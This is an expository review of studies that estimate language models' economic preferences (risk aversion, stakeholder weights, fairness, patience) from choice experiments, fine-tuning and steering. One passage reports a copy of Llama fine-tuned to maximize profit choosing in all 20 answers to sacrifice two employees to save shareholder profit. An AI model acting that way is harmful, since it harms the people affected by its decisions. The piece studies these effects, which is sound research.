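| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | B | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | B | 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | B | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | B | 25% |

Three models prefer the safer portfolio, but none would choose it reliably. Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B have the highest β and the scores that respond least to expected return, so a single answer barely reflects their preference.

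With its 30% standard deviation, B would have to offer a return of 8.2% to be as attractive as A for Qwen3 8B, and 16.3% for Ministral. That is a large difference for an investor who picked one of these models without thinking about risk.

The order of the options also matters. If each open-weight model's average position effect applied to this choice, four of the seven (Ministral, Gemma 2 and both Llamas) would favour whichever of these two portfolios came first.

 

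### Three ways of asking

Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the open-weight models with two other prompts. One gave the same numbers in a compact layout, such as "A: expected return = 6%; standard deviation = 15%". The other kept full sentences but replaced words with neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The figures in brackets are the returns portfolio B would need to match A.

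| Model | Main wording | Compact layout | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 (9.2%) | 0.0044 (9.2%) | 0.0050 (9.6%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 (8.2%) | 0.0033 (8.4%) | 0.0036 (8.6%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 (8.3%) | 0.0039 (8.8%) | 0.0021 (7.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 (9.5%) | 0.0050 (9.6%) | 0.0032 (8.3%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 (12.2%) | 0.0065 (10.9%) | 0.0051 (9.7%) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 (16.3%) | 0.0043 (9.1%) | 0.0043 (9.1%) |
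| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 (13.5%) | 0.0002 (6.1%) | 0.0058 (10.3%) |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B change little across the three wordings. Ministral's β falls by more than half under both alternative wordings, and Llama 3.1 8B becomes almost indifferent to risk in the compact layout. The three models that preferred portfolio A under the main wording all prefer B under the other two.

The ranking of the models changes too. Ministral is the most risk-averse model under the main wording, Gemma 2 in the compact layout, and Llama 3.1 8B with the synonyms. Llama 3.1 8B is also the least risk-averse of the seven in the compact layout. Its estimates span 0.0090, slightly more than the 0.0083 gap between the highest and lowest of the seven models under the main wording.

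Across all 21 estimates, differences between the models' averages account for 30% of the variance, about what chance would produce if the models had no lasting differences and only the wording mattered. Without Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises to 73%, against 29% by chance. The comparison between models is therefore meaningful for the other five, but means very little for these two, whose output scores respond most weakly to returns. Their risk aversion estimates are ratios of two small effects, so a small change in either effect can change the estimate a lot. In the compact layout, Llama's response to an extra point of return fell by about half, while its response to risk fell by 99%.

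The rewording may not have been entirely neutral. Only the main prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio", while the others ask about portfolios in general. A person might reasonably take less risk with their own savings, and average β across the seven models falls from 0.0063 to about 0.004 under both alternatives. But the prompts differ in other ways, and Qwen3 8B moves in the opposite direction. Changing only the word "your" would show whether it affects the results.

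The five commercial models have no comparable estimates, so this experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's 0.007 is as stable as Gemma 4's estimate or as unstable as Ministral's.

### Other menus, and reasoning before the answer

Changing the menus made much less difference. The main set came from an algorithm that searches for pairs in which the effects of return and risk are easiest to separate. With randomly selected pairs, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0100 and the other six models' values moved by 0.0005 or less. Only the two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking.

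The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps in the main set of menus, but only 48% to 71% in the random one. Part of the close fit in the main set therefore comes from choosing pairs with large differences. On more ordinary pairs, something besides the formula accounts for much of the model's behaviour. Position bias was also less stable than β. Qwen3 8B's bias was towards the first option in the main set, but towards the second in all ten random sets that Buchanan and Foster drew.

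They also estimated β for the four models that explained their reasoning before choosing. Reasoning had mostly increased these models' position bias, and it moved β in both directions:

| Model | β, direct answer | β, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

In the example, reasoning would switch Llama and Ministral to portfolio B and make Gemma 2's preference for A clearer.

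Asking a model for an explanation and training it to reason also have different effects on choices between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on such choices in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Conversational models often strayed further from the highest expected payoff when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. Models trained in mathematical reasoning came much closer to it, including in comparisons between versions of the same open model with and without that training. Tak and colleagues likewise found that switching on a model's built-in thinking mode made its choices more sensitive to differences in expected value.

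### What the standard errors measure

All twelve standard errors for β round to zero at three decimal places. A reader could easily take this to mean that the models' attitudes to risk are known almost exactly.

An open-weight model's output scores are fixed once the prompt is fixed, so there is no sampling noise to measure. Buchanan and Foster explain that its standard errors instead reflect how far the scores depart from the formula. Ministral's standard error is 0.0003, while rewording the prompt moved its β by 0.0070, more than 20 times as much. The commercial models' standard errors measure sampling noise, but only in repeated answers to the same prompts.

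Neither kind covers the choice of formula, which can matter a great deal. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities, to choices by 360 people. A risk parameter of 1 means neutrality in both versions, and a value near 0 means extreme risk aversion. The estimate was 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other, although the two fitted about equally well. The standard version separated aversion to losses from randomness in the choices poorly, which distorted its risk parameter.

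### Newer models and expected value

Among models from 2023 and 2024, the more advanced ones behaved more like people when they faced risk. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve of them classic questions from psychology. In one question, the participant receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In another, the participant receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the human-like answer to four of the six questions about preferences, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one.

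Telling the models to think like a rational investor increased rational answers to these questions by 4.3%. On three of the questions, adding a summary of common human mistakes and an instruction to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29%.

Later models have moved towards maximizing expected value. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the highest expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, whose answers also depended on the order of the options and on whether the question described gains or losses. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations could change with other questions.

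Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found the same trend across generations of OpenAI models. They offered each model a choice between a certain amount, from 5 to 15 tokens (points in a game), and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the certain amount at which the model was indifferent. That amount rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model that chooses it over a certain 9 tokens but not over a certain 10 scores 9.5. GPT-5.6 is therefore as close to risk-neutral as this method can detect.

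The newer models were also much harder to move with wording. Mikaelson and colleagues tried 68 variations of the prompt on four of them. Across the 80% of variations that agreed most closely, the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.01 tokens. Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9 tokens, and by a similar amount when the options changed places. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its table measures movement, so Opus 5 is the least stable.)

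Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the steadier models are calculating expected value, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when the format made this calculation easier, which supports the idea. But some models were also steady in avoiding risk, refusing the gamble under almost every wording when a bad outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank. The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are stable when one clear rule fits the situation, whatever that rule is.

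Some models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. When a gamble's average payoff was $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, but at $10 million it would accept a guaranteed payment about 8% below the average. Over the same range, the discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3 8B, the least risk-averse of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. However, Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B almost never gambled after a prompt meant to induce fear.

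Models may still rank in the same order of caution across different tasks. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models fly a simulated drone, prioritize patients and allocate investments. Each model rated the danger before it acted, so the researchers could compare the models' caution at the same level of perceived risk. Five of the six kept exactly the same order relative to one another in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving out the exception makes the agreement look stronger, but even allowing for that, chance would produce such close agreement less than once in 2,000 tries.

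Investment questions seem to make models unusually cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose, for a teachers' pension fund, between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in most of the other realistic scenarios, but here they and Opus 5 would accept a certain return more than 20% below the 7% average. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, that implies a β above 0.033, about three times Ministral's. Opus 5 explained one such choice by saying that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers, who could not easily recover. These models are far more cautious with a pension than with tokens, so a single β estimated from one kind of choice would misstate their caution in the other.

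## Testing the method on models trained to hold a known preference

When a choice experiment estimates Llama's risk aversion at 0.0091, researchers have no correct value to compare it with. They can create a case where the correct value is known by training a model on choices generated from a utility function they picked. They then give the trained model new menus, estimate its preferences in the usual way, and check whether the estimates match that function.

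A match between the trained preference and the estimated one is good evidence that both the training and the measurement worked. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the preference or the estimation may have distorted it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ran a weaker test that stated the target preference in the prompt. They told models the penalties for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferred decision, then estimated the penalties implied by the models' medical decisions. All the models had trouble adopting the stated penalties. But a model may not follow a prompt, so a stronger test uses fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

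### Three retrained managers

Foster and Rawski fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that ran their simulated firm. They wanted one copy to maximize profit, one to weigh all four stakeholder groups equally, and one to run a non-profit that gave shareholders no weight. For each copy, they generated 10,000 scenarios and calculated which option was best under the chosen utility function. They then paired two written answers to each scenario, one arguing for the best option and the other for a random alternative.

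The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model. For each pair, it tries to reduce this number:

loss = ln(1 + exp[−0.1 × (ln r(preferred) − ln r(rejected))])

Here r is the trained model's probability of giving an answer divided by the original model's. The ratios for the preferred and rejected answers both start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. Doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. The formula does not account for how much better the best option is.

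Foster and Rawski then tested the copies on scenarios they had kept out of the training data. The profit-maximizing copy should have had a shareholder weight of 1.00, but the estimate was 0.730, with 0.268 on employees and almost nothing on consumers or society. The other two copies came out as follows:

| | Equal weights: target | Equal weights: estimate | Non-profit: target | Non-profit: estimate |
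|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 0.25 | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.138 |
| Employees | 0.25 | 0.287 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| Consumers | 0.25 | 0.310 | 0.40 | 0.352 |
| Society | 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.20 | 0.270 |
| Substitution parameter | 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

Foster and Rawski had predicted that the estimates would not differ significantly from the targets. Eight of the twelve stakeholder weights did, and Foster and Rawski describe the support for their prediction as mixed. Both substitution parameters were consistent with their targets, but the estimates were imprecise. For the equal-weights copy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.601 to 1.222.

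The profit-maximizing copy put 27% of the total weight on the wrong groups, the non-profit copy 21% and the equal-weights copy 10%. Measured against the same targets, the original model misplaced 66%, 34% and 22% without prompting, and 43%, 30% and 26% with prompts describing each type of firm. Fine-tuning therefore got closer to the targets than prompting in all three cases, although the prompts never stated exact weights.

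### Mistakes that look like generosity

A model trained to choose based only on profit still seems to give weight to employees. The weight the original model gave them may have survived the training, but the estimate could also come from a model that chooses based only on profit and sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the trained model wants only profit, but its choices are noisy enough that an extra dollar of profit raises the log-odds of choosing an option by just 0.46. In a wage menu, the lowest wage always gives the highest profit, so every mistake this model makes gives money to employees. Foster and Rawski's formula turns the extra noise into a change in the weights. Assuming perfect substitution, the shareholder and employee weights must differ by 0.46, and since they add up to 1, the formula gives 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 1 and 0.

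Those figures almost exactly match the published ones because 0.46 was chosen to make them match, so the calculation shows only that noise could explain the result. Counting how often the trained model picked the most profitable option would help show whether it does, as would re-estimating the weights with the separate parameter for strength of preference that Foster and Rawski propose in their slides.

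*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses the same problem in games with several players. Researchers who assume that a model always maximizes its utility may mistake its errors for preferences. The paper's method estimates preferences together with several kinds of imperfect choice, including short-sighted planning, occasional lapses and a habit of repeating the previous move. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning.

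Random mistakes could also have distorted the size of the original model's weights for employees and shareholders. In wage menus, such mistakes pull the two weights towards each other but can't put employees ahead, so the model's slight lean towards employees needs another explanation.

### Two retrained investors

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but they trained its output scores directly instead of using written answers. They chose a target level of risk aversion, β, and calculated how large the gap between the scores of A and B should be for each pair of portfolios:

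target gap = κ × (difference in μ − β × difference in R)

As before, μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return, and κ converts value into output score. Training then adjusted the model's weights to bring the actual gaps closer to the target gaps. One version was trained to be nearly risk-neutral (β = 0.0001) and the other to be moderately risk-averse (β = 0.0045). The original model's β was 0.0091.

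The difference is large in practice. In the earlier choice between portfolio A (6% return, 15% standard deviation) and portfolio B (12% return, 30% standard deviation), the estimates imply that the original model would choose B 49% of the time, the moderately risk-averse version 85%, and the nearly risk-neutral version 99.7%.

Buchanan and Foster estimated the following values of β on menus that were not in the training data. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors they reported.

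| Target β | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence interval, but by these figures, neither does. The estimates differ from the targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors, too much for rounding to explain. These differences hardly matter in practice. In the example, the return that B would need to match A changes by at most 0.05 percentage points when the estimate replaces the target.

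### Consistency before and after training

Buchanan and Foster also repeated their consistency tests. The last row of the table converts the independence score into points of expected return, as in the earlier comparison between models.

| | Original model | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
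| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Effect of the third option, in points of return | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Measured in points of return, the irrelevant third option has much less effect on both trained versions than on the original. The independence score still fell from 0.920 to 0.800 for the moderately risk-averse version, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training made it more sensitive to that option. Training also made this version's scores respond about 19 times as strongly to returns, and the independence score falls as κ rises.

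Buchanan and Foster varied κ for the nearly neutral version. Raising the target κ from 1 to 4 cut the independence score from 0.948 to 0.496. The effect of the third option rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 points of return, still far below the original model's 4.2.

The training taught the model a risk preference, but it also penalized the model for favouring a position, answering with something other than A or B, ranking portfolios in circles, and changing its relative odds of choosing two options when a dominated third was added. The improvements therefore did not come from teaching the risk preference alone. An earlier version of the training, which concentrated on the score gaps, produced independence scores of only 0.355 for the nearly neutral target and 0.587 for the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the original model's inconsistencies are not permanent. That seems right for these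 portfolio menus, but the high scores mostly show that a model can learn to pass the tests when developers train it to.

A model can also closely match its target risk aversion and still make some inconsistent choices. The moderately risk-averse version came within about 1% of its target β but failed the transitivity test on 5 of the 120 sets of three portfolios.

### Why the portfolio estimates are closer

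The main reason is that the training and the estimation use the same formula. Buchanan and Foster trained the models so that their score gaps depended on return and risk according to this formula, then fitted it to the score gaps on new menus. If the training carries over to new menus, the estimate of β has to be close to the target. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the trained models' score gaps.

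Foster and Rawski had a harder task. They trained the model on which option was best, but their estimates also depend on how consistently the model chooses. A model that had learned the utility function perfectly might still choose more consistently than the formula assumes, which could shift the estimated weights. They also had to estimate several weights at once from a single choice per scenario instead of exact scores.

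A test by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, falls between the two. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make, and gave each character random weights on five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between flats that differed in features such as floor area and ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights, and then estimated each model's weights from 50 new choices. The estimates' correlation with the assigned weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

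This result is less precise than the portfolio result but in some ways more convincing. The weights were random, so a character was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, and the models couldn't succeed by relying on common-sense preferences. The result is also unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of weights, because the test used 100 sets instead of two or three.

When asked, the trained models could also partly describe their weights. Their descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with the weights estimated from their choices, compared with roughly zero for the original models.

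### What successful recovery supports

These results show that choice experiments can detect a preference when a model has one. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's untrained models came out as risk-averse. The method doesn't produce that result automatically, because it found almost no risk aversion in the model they trained to be nearly risk-neutral.

These results do not show that an untrained model's default is a stable preference. The formula gives a value of β for any scores that respond to returns, even when that value changes greatly with the wording, as it does for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster do not report rewording checks for the two trained versions, so it isn't clear whether the trained preferences are any more stable.

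Recovering a known preference also can't show that the formula suits a model whose preferences take a different form. A harder test would be to train a model to treat losses as twice as important as gains, then fit the same formula. If β still had a tiny standard error, researchers would know that an estimate can be precise even when the formula misdescribes the model's preferences.

### Effects outside the training task

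A trained preference can carry over to other decisions. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to balance self-interest against the moral rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. The training data came from simple economic games, but the two copies also behaved differently when setting prices against a rival. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested copy charged the price that standard theory predicts for competing firms, while the moral copy charged significantly less. The original GPT-4o charged slightly more than the theoretical price.

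Some effects of this training may be unwelcome. Foster and Rawski asked their models whether to divert a trolley towards two poorly performing employees to save $10,000 of shareholder profit. The profit-maximizing copy chose to sacrifice the employees in all 20 answers, while the original model and the other two copies never did. However, a model's answers to the same prompt barely vary at a temperature of 0.01, so the 20 answers are little more than one observation per model.

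The personality questionnaires gave conflicting results. On a test of antisocial traits, the profit-maximizing copy scored higher than the original model on psychopathy, and the non-profit copy scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. In their later slides, Foster and Rawski used a broader, 100-item questionnaire. The profit-maximizing copy's answers differed significantly from the original model's on 73 items, the equal-weights copy's on 24 and the non-profit copy's on 76. On this questionnaire, the non-profit copy seemed materialistic and entitled, and its average agreement with wanting to live in an expensive neighbourhood rose from 1.06 to 3.73.

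These questionnaires were designed for people, and their results conflict, so it is hard to say what kind of character, if any, the non-profit copy acquired. But the number of changed answers shows that training on business decisions affected responses to questions unrelated to running a firm. When companies fine-tune a model, Ivey Business School advises them to keep the original for comparison and to watch for changes beyond the task they trained it for.

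## Sharing money and searching for work: do different tasks reveal the same preference?

Fine-tuning can give a model a preference that carries over to tasks outside its training. It is harder to establish whether the preferences a model has without such fine-tuning also carry over, because most experiments measure them with a single kind of task. A few studies have used several kinds: dividing a budget, sharing money with a stranger, deciding whether to take a job, and playing a game with a partner.

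### One model, four kinds of budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each round, the model had 100 points to spend on two goods. The goods differed across four domains: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model completed 100 sets of 25 rounds in each domain, with different prices in each round of a set. The researchers also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States.

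They scored each set with the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how closely the choices fit a single set of preferences. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and a shopper spends $8 on two apples and three oranges. Later, apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and the same shopper spends $8 on three apples and two oranges. Both times, the other basket would have cost only $7. The shopper turned down each basket when it was cheaper, which no fixed preference can explain if more fruit is better than less.

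The contradiction disappears if the budget shrinks to just under 87.5%, because the shopper can then no longer afford a $7 basket. The index is the largest share of the budget at which no contradictions remain. This shopper therefore scores 0.875, and a perfectly consistent one scores 1.

GPT's consistency scores averaged at least 0.997 in all four domains, while people's averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves. But a high score doesn't require human-like wants. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose their food as if maximizing utility.

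The index also checks each domain separately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that the underlying condition requires consistency only within each context. Chen and colleagues estimated preferences with a formula like the one for the simulated firm, and these estimates are more useful for comparing domains. The weight in this table is the share of importance given to the better outcome of a gamble, money today, one's own money or meat, depending on the domain. The substitution parameter is 1 when the two goods are perfect substitutes.

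| Domain | Weight, people | Weight, GPT | Substitution, people | Substitution, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Sharing | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

People's estimates differ by domain, as one would expect, but GPT's are almost the same in all four. For example, GPT seems to have treated a stranger's income in one domain much as it treated tomatoes in another.

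Dividing the points in proportion to how much of each good one point buys would produce these numbers, because that is the best choice when both parameters are exactly 0.5. If a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, two thirds of the points go to A. GPT may have applied this simple rule to the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were.

The results with a reversed price format partly support this explanation. The researchers changed the prompt to state how many points one unit costs, instead of how many units one point buys. If GPT applied the same arithmetic, it would then buy equal amounts of both goods at any price. Its purchases did almost stop responding to prices in the risk and time domains. But its consistency also fell, to 0.698 for sharing and about 0.9 in the other domains, which this arithmetic alone would not cause.

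Consistency also fell when GPT picked from a menu of 11 options, the format closest to a discrete choice experiment. Its scores ranged from 0.780 for food to 0.908 for time. People's consistency fell too, but by less. GPT also chose the extreme options more often, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on common phrases such as "50-50 split" or "all or nothing" when a format was unfamiliar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later results from such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

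### Offering money to a stranger

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), studied sharing in more detail. It tested ten open-weight models, from the small Mistral v0.3 to Meta's Llama 4.

The main task was a version of the dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of some money. If B accepts, they divide it as A proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. Player A should therefore offer nothing if they care only about money.

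As a check, the researchers used a "pie game", in which A divides the money into two parts and B picks one. Even a selfish player should divide the money evenly in this game, and the models mostly did. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the dictator game, so its result in the pie game shows that it distinguished between the two games. The check is less informative about OLMo 2, which offered about half in both games and might just tend to answer 0.5.

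Depending on the prompt, the model advised Player A, played as Player A, or divided the money with the user. The table shows the average offers implied by the paper's regressions for prompts without a request for reasons.

| Model | Advising A | Playing as A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
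| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

The amount of money made almost no difference, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign of consistent preferences. The model's position mattered a lot for Scout and the two Mistral models. Some of that effect probably comes from following instructions, because only the advice prompt states that Player A wants as many points as possible. The gap between the other two columns is harder to explain, because both Mistral models offered the user much less than they offered an unnamed Player B, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to please the user.

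Another problem is that some of the models' apparent generosity may come from a mistake about the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of that size. That is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game a refusal makes Player A better off.

### How averse to inequality are the models?

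To measure the models' concern for fairness, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If A offers a share p, the value to A is:

V = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share that A keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for keeping less than half. A does best by offering nothing when α is below 0.5 and half when it is above 0.5.

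The researchers added random noise to make this a logit model and estimated α, β and the amount of noise, λ. They report the estimates as logarithms, which convert to an α of about 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight models they could estimate. They could not estimate Gemma 3 because it always offered nothing. They cite averages from human experiments of about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β, and conclude that most of the models are much more averse to inequality than people are.

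The offers don't contain enough information to establish the size of that difference. They show only two quantities, how quickly the choice probabilities fall on each side of an even split, but the formula has three unknowns. For OLMo 2, the published values are α = 3.68, β = 1.10 and λ = 0.37. Halving the noise and setting α = 2.09 and β = 0.30 gives exactly the same probability for every offer, but puts OLMo 2's β below the human average instead of above it.

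This is another form of the scale-noise problem. A model that usually offers half still has an α of at least 0.5, which is above the human average of 0.42, but we can't tell how far above. Varying the price of generosity would solve the problem, for example by giving B two dollars for every dollar A gives up. Chen and colleagues varied prices in this way.

The paper's two versions also summarize the comparison with humans differently. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, posted by the Kansas City Fed, Cook (2025) writes that the models' preferences may not perfectly align with typical human ones. The emphasis in the 2026 version is that they often align with human norms.

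### Changing the story, the character and the internals

Cook and colleagues then tried three ways of changing the models' offers. First, they disguised the game as a different story with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount but will receive the full price if the buyer refuses. OLMo 2's offers fell from about half to less than 12%, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. In two versions about a landlord who could reduce a tenant's rent, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered between 6% and 22%.

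Not every model became more selfish. Gemma 3 went from offering nothing to offering a rent reduction of about 13%. Phi 4 still suggested a 53% discount when the user wanted to sell leftover yen to an acquaintance. The models gave a best friend about the same discount as an acquaintance.

These stories have the same payoffs but describe different relationships. Someone who would share a windfall with a stranger has no reason to sell euros to a bank at half price. Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which people also share less as social distance grows, so a model that offers less to a currency buyer may still have a stable concern for fairness. It is more surprising for a model to make no distinction between a friend and an acquaintance.

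The second method assigned the model one of 60 fictional characters, each with an age, a job and a home town. The choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any other model. The other models mostly kept their preference for equal shares and changed the justification to suit the character. For example, when playing an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and justified the offer by citing professional values.

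The third method changed the model's internal activity directly. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity. Adding a multiple of this difference as the model ran moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 offered equal shares at extreme settings.

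These adjustments, called control vectors, were built from the currency story but also worked in the original dictator game. This suggests that the models represent fairness and self-interest similarly in both settings, although their default offers differ.

### Taking a job or waiting for a better one

The second part of the study measures patience. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. If the worker accepts an offer, they earn that wage every day until they die. Otherwise, they wait for another offer. Each day, the worker has a small chance of dying.

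The lowest wage a worker will accept reveals the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day, offers of $150 and $250 are equally likely, and there is no risk of death. Refusing $150 costs $50 today in return for an even chance of earning $100 more every day from tomorrow. If d is the discount factor, the worker is indifferent when:

150 / (1 − d) = 100 + d × 200 / (1 − d)

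This gives d = 0.5. A more patient worker refuses the $150 job, and a less patient one takes it.

The models' average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A factor of 0.5 means that a dollar tomorrow is worth only 50 cents today, and people are normally far more patient than that. The estimates were also unstable even for one model and one prompt, typically with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 when the researchers changed the benefit, the wages and the risk of death.

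A discount factor was often impossible to calculate. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any offer, and nearly every model sometimes took a wage below the benefit. Gemma 3 did best, but even when there was a clear lowest wage it would accept, a discount factor could explain that wage only 81% of the time. The figure was 68% for Phi 4 and 44% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a version with extra training in reasoning.

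A higher risk of death should also make a worker less willing to wait for a better offer. But the risk had no clear effect on the lowest wage that seven of the eight models would accept, and OLMo 2 required a higher wage as the risk rose. The models may have been comparing wages with the average offer instead of weighing the present against the future.

Changing the story had large effects here too. Cook and colleagues also presented the job-search problem as selling a financial asset that pays a regular dividend. With the other settings at their averages and the benefit below the average wage, Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.18 for the asset and 0.64 for the job. Phi 4's was 0.58 for the asset and 0.20 for the job, so which of the two models is more patient depends on the story.

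This is a more serious failure than the smaller offers in the currency story. The sums and risks are the same, and the asset involves no friend or stranger whose interests might justify a different answer. People may well treat a job differently from an investment, but it is hard to see why that would make one model much more patient and the other much less patient.

The other two methods worked less well than in the dictator game. Fictional characters explained about 1% of the variation in Gemma 3's answers. Control vectors moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

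### Do simple choices predict behaviour in games?

Sharing and patience are different preferences, so the Federal Reserve study can't show whether two tasks reveal the same one. Abels and colleagues tested this directly with the joint model of preferences and decision errors they introduced in October 2026. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B two sets of tasks.

The first set contained 15 simple choice tests. Ten were established tests for people, and five were new. In one, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient. In another, it chooses between keeping tokens and paying to retire pollution permits.

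The second set consisted of three games, each lasting one to five rounds with a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed:

- In the public goods game, contributing tokens costs the player something and benefits the partner.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them.
- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared resource that can run out.

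The same formula describes preferences in all of these tasks:

V = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × other's money] − q × money gap + e × environment

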